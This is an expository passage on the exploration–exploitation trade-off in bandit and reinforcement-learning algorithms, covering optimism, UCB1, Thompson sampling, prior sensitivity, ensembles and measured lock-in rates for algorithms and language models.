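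A first reward of r moves an estimate from 5 to 4.5 + 0.1r, which is almost always below the 5 of an untried action. The learner therefore tries all ten actions in the first ten rounds. In round 11 it returns to the action with the highest first reward, which is often the best action, but the second reward lowers that estimate to about 4 and the learner switches to another action. An action worth 0 needs about a dozen tries before its estimate falls below 1.55, the average value of the best action in this test.

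The constant step size matters because, with a running average, the first reward replaces the starting value, so a high starting value guarantees only that the learner tries each action once. In the safe-and-risky example, such a learner does no better than the greedy learner that locks in 43% of the time.

A constant step size makes the starting value fade gradually, but it also keeps the estimate from settling. With α = 0.1, seven failures in a row lower any estimate of 1 or less to below 0.5. In an endless run, a greedy learner with this step size will therefore eventually abandon the risky action, however high its estimate started. A streak of seven failures takes about 6,500 tries on average, but milder bad luck is usually enough to cause this much sooner. A test of 1,000 rounds can still miss much of this effect. Optimistic starting values also don't help when rewards change late in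 the run, because their effect has faded by then.

### Optimism as imaginary successes

With a running average, the designer can make the optimism last longer by giving the learner m imaginary successes of the risky action before the first round. The estimate after S real successes and F real failures is then

(m + S)/(m + S + F),

which starts at 1. After 100 real tries, five imaginary successes make up less than 5% of the data.

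The learner takes the risky action as long as m + S is at least F. It abandons the action when real failures outnumber real successes by m + 1, so the walk from the earlier gambler's ruin calculation must fall m + 1 steps instead of one. The probability of ever falling one step is 3/7, so the probability of lock-in is (3/7)^(m+1). The table also covers a risky action that pays 1 with probability 0.55, and the loss from optimism when that probability is 0.3 and the safe action is better.

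| Imaginary successes | Lock-in, p = 0.7 | Lock-in, p = 0.55 | Total expected regret, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 82% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 18% | 67% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 30% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.009% | 11% | 5.5 |

Each imaginary success multiplies the lock-in probability by 3/7 when the risky action is good, and adds only 0.5 to regret when it is bad. Ten imaginary successes also protect far better than ten compulsory tries, which left an 11% chance of lock-in at p = 0.7, because real tries can fail.

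The probability never reaches zero, because m + 1 straight failures can outweigh any fixed m. Poole and Mackworth warn of such unlucky runs in *Exploration and Exploitation* and note that a designer can combine optimistic starting values with other exploration methods.

The amount of optimism needed depends on the length of the run. With m = 8, the expected regret from lock-in over 1,000 rounds is about 0.1. Keeping it that low over a million rounds requires m = 16. In general, m has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a designer who sets it in advance has to know how long the run will be.

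### Optimism in problems with states

When actions have delayed effects, optimism has an advantage over random choices because it can lead the learner through a whole sequence of untried actions. In the chain of three states, if the estimates for moving on and for the risky action start at 1, the learner moves on twice and tries the risky action in its first episode, without any random choices. The maximum in the Q-learning target also passes optimism back along the chain. While the risky action's estimate is high, the target for moving on from state 2 is high too, which helps keep the estimate for moving on from state 1 high.

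The drawback is that overestimates spread in the same way. Poole and Mackworth point out that a state looks bad only when all its actions do, and this takes a long time if they lead to other states that still look good. Learning is fastest when the starting values are close to the final ones, so deliberate overestimates slow it down.

*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) explains that the usual ways of setting a neural network's initial weights give action values near zero. If rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest possible value, so these networks start out pessimistic. In the paper's example, one action pays 0.1 and another pays 1, and both estimates start at zero. A greedy learner picks its first action at random, that action's estimate rises above zero, and the learner then repeats it forever, even if it pays only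 0.1.

A designer can easily make a network start with high estimates by raising a constant in its final layer. But the optimism does not last, because training one action's estimate also moves the others through shared weights. Suppose again that the risky action's estimate moves 0.6 times as far as the safe action's. If both start at 3 and training lowers the safe action's estimate to 0.5, the risky action's estimate falls to about 1.5 before the learner has ever tried that action. With a factor close to 1, almost all the optimism would disappear.

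In a simple curve-fitting task, Rashid and colleagues started ten networks with a high output everywhere and trained them on the same few points. Away from those points, the networks no longer agreed, and their outputs did not reliably stay high. This matters because an exploring learner needs high estimates where it has no data.

Their solution, called OPIQ, keeps the optimism outside the network. The learner counts how often it has taken each action in each state, N(s,a), and uses

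Q⁺(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C/(N(s,a) + 1)^M,

where C sets the size of the bonus and M how quickly it fades. In the two-action example, take C = 1 and M = 2, and suppose the learner tries the poor action first and learns its value of 0.1. That action's total is 0.1 + 1/4 = 0.35, while the untried action's is 0 + 1 = 1, so the learner tries the other action next.

OPIQ also uses Q⁺ in the target, so an untried action in state 3 makes moving on from state 1 look attractive. Without this, the bonus would affect the learner only after it reached state 3.

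The bonus in Q⁺ depends only on the count, so it does not grow while the learner ignores an action. With C = 1 and M = 2, one failure on the first try would reduce the risky action's total to 0.25, below the safe action's 0.5. OPIQ therefore also adds a count-based bonus to the rewards. Rashid and colleagues prove an efficiency guarantee for the tabular version of the full method. They also show that removing either the reward bonus or the optimism in choosing actions can make regret grow in proportion to time on simple problems.

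Experiments compared OPIQ with other deep Q-learners on tasks with rare rewards. On a chain of 100 states, raising the network's initial output helped considerably, but OPIQ did better still. In a maze with images as input, raising the initial output had very little effect, and none of the rival methods found the goal. One rival added a count-based bonus to its rewards but chose actions by its ordinary value estimates. A version of OPIQ that differed from this rival only in using optimism to choose actions did find the goal.

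OPIQ also did best in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where it reliably explored 12 rooms in a quarter of the usual training time, though this result comes from only four runs. The method depends on a sensible way of counting situations. Exact game images seldom repeat, so Rashid and colleagues counted reduced versions of them, which treats similar situations as the same.

### The upper confidence bound

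The best-known upper confidence bound algorithm for bandits is UCB1, which Auer and colleagues derived from an earlier method by Agrawal. The learner tries each action once. From then on, in round t, it takes the action with the highest value of

estimate + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried that action. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

The bonus comes from the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, by which the average of n rewards is at least x below the true value with probability at most e^(−2nx²). Auer and colleagues set this bound to 1/t⁴, which requires 2nx² = 4 ln t and gives x = √(2 ln t / n). For any given n, the estimate plus the bonus is therefore at least as high as the true value, except with probability at most 1/t⁴. Because this probability limit shrinks as t increases, the bonus of an untaken action has to grow.

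In the safe-and-risky example, the learner knows the safe action's value and gives it no bonus. After n straight failures, the risky action's estimate is 0, and the learner tries it again once its bonus, √(2 ln t / n), reaches the safe action's value of 0.5. This happens at t = e^(n/8).

| Straight failures | Earliest round for the next try |
|---|---|
| 27 | 30 |
| 40 | 149 |
| 60 | 1,809 |
| 80 | 22,027 |

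If the risky action fails on every try from the start, the learner first takes the safe action in round 28, after 27 failures. By round 30, the bonus is large enough for the learner to try the risky action again. The waits between tries then grow exponentially, but they always end. An action that always fails gets about 8 ln t tries by round t, or 55 in the first 1,000 rounds and 110 in the first million.

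When the risky action succeeds 70% of the time, UCB1 almost never leaves it, because 27 failures in a row have a probability below 10⁻¹⁴. When the risky action succeeds only 30% of the time, such strong optimism leads to high regret, because the learner keeps trying the action until the bonus falls to about 0.2, which takes about 50 ln t tries. Over 1,000 rounds, this comes to roughly 345 tries and a regret of 69. Starting with five imaginary successes would have led to a regret of 3, and a plain greedy learner would have had a regret of 0.5.

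### Logarithmic regret

UCB1's guarantee covers any set of actions with rewards between 0 and 1, and the learner does not have to know any of their values in advance. Suppose it takes an inferior action, whose true value is Δ below the best, in round t. At least one of three things must then be true:

1. The best action's average is below its true value by at least its bonus.
2. The inferior action's average is above its true value by at least its bonus.
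3. The inferior action's bonus is more than Δ/2.

If all three were false, the best action's index (its estimate plus its bonus) would be above its true value. The inferior action's index would be below its true value plus Δ, which equals the best action's true value. The learner would therefore have chosen the best action.

Condition 3 can hold only while the inferior action has had fewer than 8 ln t/Δ² tries. Conditions 1 and 2 each have probability at most 1/t⁴ for given numbers of tries. There are at most t² combinations of those numbers, so the total probability in round t is at most 2/t², and the sum over all rounds is at most π²/3, or about 3.3. The expected number of times the learner takes the inferior action in T rounds is therefore at most

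8 ln T/Δ² + 1 + π²/3.

Each try adds Δ to the regret, so that action contributes at most 8 ln T/Δ plus a small constant. In *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Cesa-Bianchi simplifies the total bound for K actions to (8K/Δ) ln T + 5K, where Δ is now the gap between the best and second-best actions.

If the learner also had to estimate the safe action's value, the gap of 0.2 would give a bound of about 1,390 wrong choices in 1,000 rounds, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 2,770 wrong choices, or a regret of about 550. Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε of 0.1 has a regret of about 10,000 over the same period. UCB1 achieves logarithmic regret without any information about the gap, whereas epsilon-greedy with a decaying ε needs that information.

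The factor of 8 leaves room for improvement, since the lowest achievable number of wrong choices can be a sixteenth of UCB1's bound or less, depending on the rewards. Auer and colleagues also tested UCB1-Tuned, which uses a smaller bonus for actions whose rewards vary little. In most of their simulations it did about as well as epsilon-greedy with a carefully tuned decay, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

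Extending the bonus to problems with states is harder. Poole and Mackworth describe a version that replaces t with the number of visits to the current state. They caution that the theory behind the bonus assumes independent samples, which are rare in reinforcement learning. In the chain, this bonus grows for the risky action only when the learner visits state 3, so a learner that stays in state 1 gets no new reason to try it. OPIQ addresses this problem by using optimism in the target.

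### Why the bonus must keep growing

Suppose the learner uses a bonus of √(1/n), where n is the number of times it has tried the action, so the bonus shrinks with each try and never grows. After four straight failures of the risky action, the bonus is 0.5. This ties the risky action with the safe one, and the learner breaks the tie in favor of the risky action. After a fifth failure, the bonus falls to 0.447 and the learner switches to the safe action. The bonus then stays at 0.447, so the learner never tries the risky action again.

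The probability of five failures at the start is 0.24%. Other unlucky sequences, such as one success and seven failures, raise the total probability of lock-in to about 0.4%. This is about a hundredth of the greedy learner's 43%, but regret still grows in proportion to time. Regret averages roughly 700 over a million rounds, and nearly all of it comes from the few runs that lock in.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that no bonus of this kind is wide enough. In this version of their model, each customer rates a product anywhere within √(η/n) of its average, where η is a constant. If the better product is ahead by a small enough margin, the probability that nobody ever chooses it again after the initial samples is at least of order

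√((1 + η)/N₀) × e^(−O(η)),

where N₀ is the number of initial samples of each product, and the notation O(η) hides a constant factor. Setting η to zero gives the failure rate for greedy customers. A wider interval makes failure exponentially rarer, but for any fixed η the probability does not shrink as more customers arrive. The theorem requires N₀ to be large relative to η. A companion result covers smaller samples, but there a limited number of customers may still choose the better product before the rest abandon it.

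The result applies to any way of choosing a value within the interval, including a random draw. Optimism makes the best use of the interval, though. When every customer uses the top of it, Banihashem and colleagues prove that expected regret is at most of order

T × e^(−Ω(η)) + η

for a given pair of products, where Ω(η) is at least some constant times η. The first term is the cost of lock-in and the second the cost of exploration. Keeping the first term small as T grows requires η to be proportional to ln T. UCB1 has this property, since its bonus corresponds to η = 2 ln t. That is about 14 after 1,000 rounds and 28 after a million. The imaginary successes followed the same pattern, because m also had to grow with the logarithm of the run length.

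### A few optimists are enough

Banihashem and colleagues also consider a group in which each customer is independently an optimist with probability q. The others can choose any value within their confidence intervals, including the most pessimistic one. The regret bound keeps the same form, except that the exploration term rises from η to η/q if the intervals have the same width for everyone.

Optimistic customers keep trying the better product until there is enough data on it. All the customers read the same reviews, so everyone's confidence interval for that product narrows, and eventually even pessimistic customers rate it above the worse one.

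In the safe-and-risky example, suppose that one customer in ten follows UCB1 and the others are greedy. If the risky action fails on its first try, the greedy customers switch to the safe action. The UCB1 customers keep trying the risky one, about once every ten rounds. Its estimated value takes 2.5 more tries on average to recover, or about 25 rounds, and the greedy customers then return to it. After that, unlike random explorers, the UCB1 customers have no reason to go back to the safe action, because they already know its value.

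A fixed level of optimism still leaves a small chance that the whole group fails. Regret grows only logarithmically if the optimists' η rises with ln T and their share of the group stays constant.

### Too much exploration when there are many actions

Optimism makes the learner try every action it has little data on, which is wasteful when there are very many actions. Bayati and colleagues show that standard UCB performs poorly when the number of actions is well above the square root of the number of rounds.

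Suppose there are 1,000 actions, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds. Trying each action once adds about 500 to the regret. UCB1's bonus after that first try is 3.7, several times the range of the rewards. If the learner spread its choices evenly, it would have tried each action ten times by the last round, and the bonus would still be about 1.36. The learner would spend most of the run testing actions that a greedy learner would already have dropped.

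As with the greedy learner, the remedy is to use only a random subset of about √T actions. In this example, that means 100 actions, so the first pass adds about 50 to the regret instead of 500. The best of the 100 has an average value of 0.990, compared with 0.999 for the best of all 1,000, which adds about 90 to the regret over the whole run. Bayati and colleagues prove that UCB on such a subset has the lowest possible rate of regret, up to logarithmic factors.

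It still did worse than a greedy learner in their simulations. With so many good actions available, strong protection against lock-in can reduce reward more than lock-in itself does.

### Rare runs with very high regret

Researchers have also designed algorithms that explore as little as possible. For a given family of reward distributions, some of them attain Lai and Robbins's lower bound on expected regret exactly. One is KL-UCB, which fits its confidence bounds to the reward distribution, and another is Thompson sampling. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that this efficiency has a price. For essentially all continuous reward distributions, the probability that regret exceeds a large number x is roughly

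P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x,

for x up to a constant fraction of the number of rounds. The approximation ignores factors that change slowly compared with x.

For two actions with normally distributed rewards of variance 1 whose means differ by 0.2, Fan and Glynn's formulas for typical behaviour give a regret of about 138 after a million rounds, with a standard deviation of about 53. If regret were normally distributed, it would almost never reach 1,000, but with a 1/x tail it does so in roughly one run in a thousand, and reaches 100,000 in roughly one in a hundred thousand.

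Those runs resemble lock-in. Fan and Glynn show that large regret most likely arises when the best action gives low rewards on its first few tries and the learner then seldom takes it. The inferior actions' average rewards remain normal throughout.

A rough calculation explains the 1/x. Suppose that after n tries, the best action's average is y below the inferior action's true value. With a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), the learner neglects the best action until about round x = e^(ny²/2). For normal rewards, the probability of such a low average is about e^(−n(y+Δ)²/2). When y is much larger than the gap Δ, this is close to e^(−ny²/2), which is 1/x. The growing bonus eventually brings the learner back to the best action, but after a very bad start this can take longer than the run lasts.

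Rewards of 0 or 1 limit how bad an action's early results can be. In the safe-and-risky example, the risky action fails n times in a row with probability 0.3ⁿ, and UCB1 then doesn't try it again until about round e^(n/8). The probability that UCB1 neglects the action until round x therefore falls roughly as 1/x¹⁰, so disastrous runs are far rarer in this example.

The efficient algorithms are also sensitive to wrong assumptions. If the best action's rewards vary more than the designer assumed, bad starts become more common, but the bonus stays the same. In the rough calculation, doubling the variance changes the tail from 1/x to 1/√x, and expected regret then grows at least about as fast as √T instead of ln T. Fan and Glynn prove that a large enough variance can bring this growth arbitrarily close to linear in T. Rewards correlated over time have a similar effect.

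More exploration reduces both risks. Fan and Glynn show that exploring 1 + b times as much changes the tail to about 1/x^(1+b). Doubling the exploration would reduce the chance of a regret above 1,000 from one in a thousand to roughly one in a million, but it would raise the typical regret in the example from about 138 to about 276. A designer who cares only about the average has little reason to accept that trade, but it makes more sense for someone who will run the algorithm only once.

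## Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling draws a value for each action at random from the learner's beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. Uncertainty about an action therefore gives it a chance of being taken, rather than a bonus as in upper confidence bound methods. Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for clinical trials. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) recount in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* that researchers largely ignored it until two influential articles showed how well it worked in practice. Companies including Microsoft, Google and Netflix have since used it.

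### The algorithm for rewards of 0 and 1

When rewards are 0 or 1, an action's true value is its success probability, and the learner can describe its beliefs about that probability with a Beta distribution. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If the learner starts there and sees S successes and F failures, Bayes' rule gives Beta(S + 1, F + 1), which has an average of (S + 1)/(S + F + 2) and narrows as the data accumulate. Each round then has three steps:

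1. For every action, draw a value from Beta(S + 1, F + 1), using that action's own counts.
2. Take the action with the highest draw.
3. Add 1 to that action's S if the reward is 1, or to its F if the reward is 0.

A greedy learner with the same beliefs would use the average in step 1 instead of a draw, and the rest of the algorithm would be identical.

Each draw is a possible success probability, not a possible reward. If an action has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, its draws are almost always close to 0.6, although each reward is still either 0 or 1.

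The learner takes each action with exactly the probability it assigns to that action being best. This is because it draws a set of values, one per action, according to the probabilities it assigns to them, and takes the action with the highest value. In an example from Russo and colleagues, a learner has tried two actions 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third only five times, with two successes. It takes them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, whereas epsilon-greedy would explore the second and third equally.

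### The safe-and-risky example

The learner knows the safe action's value, so its draw for that action is always 0.5. It takes the risky action whenever the risky action's draw is above 0.5. With a uniform prior, the probability of this is the same as the probability of getting at most S heads in S + F + 1 tosses of a fair coin.

The probability of choosing the risky action is 50% before the first try. After one failure it is 25%, the probability of getting no heads in two fair coin tosses. After rewards of 1, 0 and 0, which make the greedy learner abandon the risky action for good, it is still 31%. After n straight failures it is 0.5ⁿ⁺¹, which is never zero.

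| Straight failures | Chance of a risky try per round | Average wait for the next try | Probability of this start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4 rounds | 30% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 16 rounds | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 64 rounds | 0.24% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 2,048 rounds | 0.0006% |

While the learner plays the safe action, its beliefs about the risky action don't change, so its chance of trying the risky action again stays the same each round. Because that chance is positive, the learner is certain to try the risky action again eventually, without the growing bonus that UCB needs.

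Each further failure doubles the wait but multiplies the probability of such a bad start by 0.3, so the contribution of these starts to the expected wait is multiplied by 0.6. This contribution also shrinks with each failure for any other risky action that is better than the safe one, because the action's failure probability is below one half. Summing the expected waits over every possible record of successes and failures gives an expected total of between 14 and 15 safe choices, however long the run, and an expected regret of about 3. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected regret is about 86 for the greedy learner and about 17 for epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1.

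This protection works because an estimate can easily be far too low only when it is based on little data, which also makes the belief wide. After one failure, the risky action has an average of 0.33 and a 25% chance of another try. Ten successes in 30 tries give nearly the same average, 0.34, but a chance of only 3.5%. With 100 successes in 300 tries, the chance is a few in a billion. By then the action is almost certainly worse than the safe one, so the learner loses very little by ignoring it.

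Russo and colleagues compared greedy selection with Thompson sampling on three actions with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, running each rule 10,000 times for 1,000 rounds each time. Some greedy runs settled on an inferior action, but the vast majority of Thompson sampling runs were choosing the best action by the last round.

### Regret bounds

For K actions with rewards of 0 or 1, Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, prove that expected regret from a uniform prior is at most

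(1 + ε) × Σ Δᵢ ln T / d(μᵢ, μ\*) + O(K/ε²)

for any ε between 0 and 1. The sum is over the inferior actions, Δᵢ is an action's gap to the best one, and

d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

measures how easily data can distinguish the two success probabilities. The leading term matches Lai and Robbins's lower bound. A second bound, of order √(KT ln T), holds however small the gaps are.

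Suppose the safe action pays 1 with probability 0.5 and the learner must also estimate its value. Then d(0.5, 0.7) is 0.087, and the leading term of Thompson sampling's bound is about 2.3 ln T, or 32 after a million rounds. UCB1's guarantee for the same problem is about 550. This comparison somewhat overstates Thompson sampling's advantage, because its bound also contains a constant that may be large. If the risky action succeeds only 30% of the time, Thompson sampling tries it about 12 ln T times in the long run, compared with about 50 ln T for UCB1.

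Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, prove a similar regret bound and a result more directly relevant to lock-in. Let N(t) be the number of times the learner has taken the best action by round t. For some b between 0 and 1 that depends on the problem, the sum of P(N(t) ≤ tᵇ) over all rounds is finite. Therefore, with probability 1, N(t) exceeds tᵇ from some round onwards, so the learner never permanently abandons the best action.

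They argue that, with two actions, the best action can have a low count only if there is a very long gap between two of its tries. During the first half of such a gap, the learner takes the inferior action so often that its draws for that action settle near the true value. The belief about the best action stays as wide as it was, so each remaining round has the same chance of a draw high enough for that action to be chosen, which makes a long series of losing draws very unlikely. Long delays are still possible, and Thompson sampling is among the algorithms that Fan and Glynn describe as having heavy-tailed regret.

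In experiments that Agrawal and Goyal cite, Thompson sampling also performed better than other methods when rewards arrived late or in batches. They suggest that random choice makes a learner less likely to get trapped in an early bad decision while it waits for feedback.

### Priors that bring lock-in back

These guarantees start from a uniform prior. If the learner is initially certain that the risky action's success probability is below 0.45, every draw falls below 0.5 and it never tries the action. A Beta prior always gives high values some probability, but that probability can be tiny. With a Beta(1, 21) prior, which is the belief a uniform prior would give after 20 failures, the learner tries the risky action in about one round in two million, which amounts to lock-in over a run of 1,000 rounds.

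Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, work out the lost reward for a learner that considers only two possible models. In the safe-and-risky example, the models could give the risky action success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the learner gives the true value, 0.7, a prior probability p, it takes the risky action with probability p. With p = 0.001, it waits an average of 1,000 rounds for the first try and, if that try fails, about 2,300 more for the second.

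When the prior probability p is small, worst-case regret is of order √(T/p). Liu and Li prove that this rate is tight, using an example in which one action averages 1/2 under both models, much like the safe action. Making p 100 times smaller makes worst-case regret ten times larger. Because √(T/p) grows more slowly than T, a low but positive prior probability causes a long delay in this setting rather than permanent lock-in.

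Part of their proof helps explain why the delays hurt performance. As long as the true model is among the candidates, the expected value of 1/pₜ, where pₜ is the learner's probability for the true model in round t, stays constant. In the two-model version of the safe-and-risky example, 1/pₜ is also the average wait for the next risky try. In most runs the wait soon becomes short, but in a few it becomes so long that the average over all runs stays the same.

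A prior harms Thompson sampling when it wrongly treats the actual problem as unlikely. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) shows that for any prior, expected regret over T rounds with K actions is at most 14√(TK), averaged over problems drawn from that prior. A greedy learner has no such guarantee, even with an accurate prior. For a learner that faces many related problems, *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) suggests exploring in the first few to estimate the prior, then using that estimate in the rest.

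Lock-in can be permanent when none of the learner's models is correct. Suppose the safe action's rewards vary around 0.5 and the risky action's around 0.7, and the learner considers two models. Model A gives the safe and risky actions averages of 0.5 and 0.3, so it recommends the safe one. Model B gives them 0.2 and 0.7, so it recommends the risky one. Each model is right only about the action it recommends. Each reward from the safe action therefore tends to raise the probability of model A, which makes the learner more likely to choose the safe action again.

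Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, call this the self-confirming regime. They prove that when rewards are normally distributed, the learner's beliefs eventually concentrate on one of the two models, and that chance and the early rewards determine which. If beliefs concentrate on model A, the learner loses 0.2 per round from then on. In the opposite case, where each model's recommended action produces evidence against that model, the learner switches between the actions forever, and regret again grows in proportion to time.

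### Beliefs that are too narrow

Exact beliefs are easy to compute when they are Beta distributions but usually impossible to compute for complex models such as neural networks, so programs sample from an approximation. If the approximation is too narrow, the program tries an underestimated action less often.

Suppose a bug makes the learner count every reward twice. Once there is some data, its beliefs have about 70% of their proper spread. After n straight failures of the risky action, the chance of another try is 0.5²ⁿ⁺¹, so each failure multiplies the wait by four. Since 4 × 0.3 is more than 1, longer losing streaks add more to the expected regret than shorter ones. The learner still returns to the risky action eventually, but its expected regret grows without limit as the run gets longer, although much more slowly than the run itself.

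Cutting off the tails of the beliefs does more damage. If the learner accepts only draws from the middle 95% of its belief, five straight failures at the start lower the highest possible draw to 0.46, and the learner never tries the risky action again. That start alone has a probability of 0.24%. Full Thompson sampling avoids the failure that Banihashem and colleagues proved for fixed-width intervals, because its effective intervals widen with the logarithm of the run length.

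Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, simulated two actions with normally distributed rewards averaging 0.6 and 0.5. The prior favoured the worse action, with a mean of 0.9 against 0.1 for the better one. A learner that sampled from beliefs with 0.3 times the correct spread mostly took the worse action over 100 rounds and had higher regret than exact Thompson sampling. This error is severe, because narrowing the beliefs that much would normally take about 11 times as much data. In the safe-and-risky example, one failure would count as 11, and the chance of another try would fall from 25% to one in 4,096.

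They also prove that an approximation can be close to the exact beliefs by a standard measure and still cause permanent lock-in. One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the approximation to the exact beliefs, which variational inference, a common technique, tries to minimise. This divergence is large when the approximation includes values that are very unlikely under the exact beliefs, but it can stay small when the approximation leaves out plausible values.

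Suppose the learner's exact beliefs give the safe action a 95% chance of being best. An approximation that deletes the other 5% has a divergence of ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. The learner then always takes the safe action and learns nothing about the risky one, so neither its beliefs nor the divergence changes. Exact Thompson sampling would try the risky action about once in 20 rounds. The theorem uses an approximation designed to fail and certain kinds of prior. It shows that an approximation can fail this way despite a small divergence, but not how often practical approximations do.

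The remedy is to add random exploration. Phan and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than time if the learner also picks an action at random with a slowly decaying probability, such as 1/t in round t. For this kind of error, the guarantee holds even if the divergence is large. In their simulations, random exploration lowered regret for the beliefs that were too narrow but did not help a learner whose beliefs were 4.5 times too wide, because it already explored too much. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) extends the analysis to linear bandits and also notes that a bound on one such divergence is not enough.

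### Bootstrapped estimates

The bootstrap produces random estimates without computing beliefs. The learner randomly resamples its past rewards, with repeats allowed, and uses the average of the new sample as its draw. This fails if the risky action's first reward is 0, because every resample then contains only that 0. In the safe-and-risky example, a bootstrap learner that tries the risky action once at the start locks in with probability 30%. After a first success it is protected from lock-in, because there is always some chance that a resample contains enough copies of the 1 to favor the risky action.

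Osband and Van Roy (2015), in *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration*, give an example where failure is almost certain. One action always gives a reward of 0.01. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.02 and otherwise 0, so its expected reward is twice as high. With probability 98%, the better action gives 0 on its first try and the learner never takes it again.

Adding artificial data solves the problem. If the learner gives each action one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the risky action's record after a first failure is 1, 0 and 0, and resamples can vary again. One version of the method gives the rewards random weights instead of resampling them. Osband and Van Roy show that, with the artificial data, this version draws from the same distribution as Thompson sampling with a uniform prior. The chance of retrying the risky action after one failure is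 again 25%.

### Ensembles with random prior functions

In deep Q-learning, an ensemble of networks plays the role of the bootstrap, with each network trained on a different random part of the learner's experience. At the start of each episode, the learner picks one network at random and follows its greedy choices until the episode ends. This lets it take a long sequence of exploratory actions. But if the learner has never seen a reward, all the networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, much as every resample of a single 0 is 0.

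Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each network its own artificial starting belief. Network k's estimate is

Qₖ(s,a) = fₖ(s,a) + pₖ(s,a),

where fₖ is the part that learns and pₖ is a second network with random weights that never change. Training fits the sum to the data. Where there is plenty of data, fₖ compensates for pₖ and the networks agree. Elsewhere, their estimates continue to differ, and some are likely to be high. For linear models with normally distributed noise, a version of this procedure produces exact draws from the learner's beliefs.

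Each network also uses its own estimates in its Q-learning targets, so a high estimate for one action raises the values of the earlier actions that lead to it. In the chain of three states, suppose one network's estimate for the untried risky action is 0.9. With γ = 0.9, that network learns values of 0.81 for moving on from state 2 and 0.73 for moving on from state 1, both above the safe action's 0.5. When the learner picks this network, it moves on twice and tries the risky action.

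Osband and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 networks on larger chains, where each step towards the reward carries a small penalty and any wrong turn forfeits the reward. Ensembles without prior functions did much better than epsilon-greedy but could not solve the longest chains, of up to 60 steps. With prior functions, the number of episodes needed to solve a chain of length N grew roughly as N³, compared with 2ᴺ for random exploration. On a task of swinging up a pole and balancing it, only the version with prior functions ever earned a positive reward. Prior functions also helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, although that result averages only three runs.

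Thompson sampling needs random outputs whose spread depends on the amount of data. Some researchers have used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to represent uncertainty. Osband and colleagues show that a network trained with dropout on many copies of a dataset has the same spread of outputs as one trained on a single copy. A learner that relies on dropout therefore cannot distinguish an action that failed once from one that failed a thousand times.

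A more recent approach uses a trained sequence model to generate the outcomes the learner has not seen. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) proves a bound on this method's regret per round. The bound includes a penalty for an imperfect model, which does not shrink as the run gets longer. The paper defends the penalty by pointing to the same sensitivity to priors, in which a learner whose prior gives the best action too low a probability of being best may explore it too little.

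## Measured rates of lock-in in bandit algorithms and language models

In the safe-and-risky example, arithmetic gives the probability of lock-in. For harder problems, and for language models that choose actions by reading a written record of past rewards, researchers run the learner many times and count how often it locks in.

### Suffix failures and greedy choices

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) counts suffix failures, which are runs in which the learner never takes the best action from a given round, usually the halfway point, to the end. It uses this measure because a run of a few hundred rounds cannot prove that a learner has abandoned an action forever. The paper also records the greedy-choice frequency, the share of rounds in which the learner takes an action with the highest average reward so far.

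Average reward can hide lock-in. Suppose a flawed learner locks in to the safe action at the start of one run in ten and takes the risky action in every round of the others. Over 100 rounds, the locked-in run earns 20 less than a perfect learner would, so the flawed learner's average is only 2 lower. The total reward of a run has a standard deviation of about 4.6 from luck alone. With ten runs of each learner, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 2, so a researcher could easily miss the flaw. The median is even less useful, because a greedy learner stays with the risky action in 57% of runs and so has a median regret of zero.

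Suffix failures can also be misleading, because a single random try of the best action prevents one. With five actions and ε = 0.1, an epsilon-greedy learner that wrongly prefers an inferior action still picks the best one by chance in 2% of rounds, so it has only about a 5% chance of missing it for 150 rounds in a row. A UCB learner, on the other hand, may record a suffix failure only because the run ended before its next try.

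A learner that always chooses at random also has almost no suffix failures. To detect such learners, Krishnamurthy and colleagues measure the share of rounds in which the learner takes its least-chosen action. If that share stays high, the learner is failing to use what it has learned. They call this a uniform-like failure.

### Four algorithms on the same tasks

Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran three standard algorithms 1,000 times each on a bandit with five actions. One action paid 1 with probability 0.6, and the others paid 1 with probability 0.4. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used five actions with normally distributed rewards of variance 1, and drew new true values for the actions in each of 64 runs of 300 rounds. The table gives the suffix-failure rates.

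| | Krishnamurthy and colleagues, from round 50 of 100 | The same, from round 100 of 200 | Chen and colleagues, from round 50 of 300 | The same, from round 150 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 48% | 47% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| UCB | 2% | 2% | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

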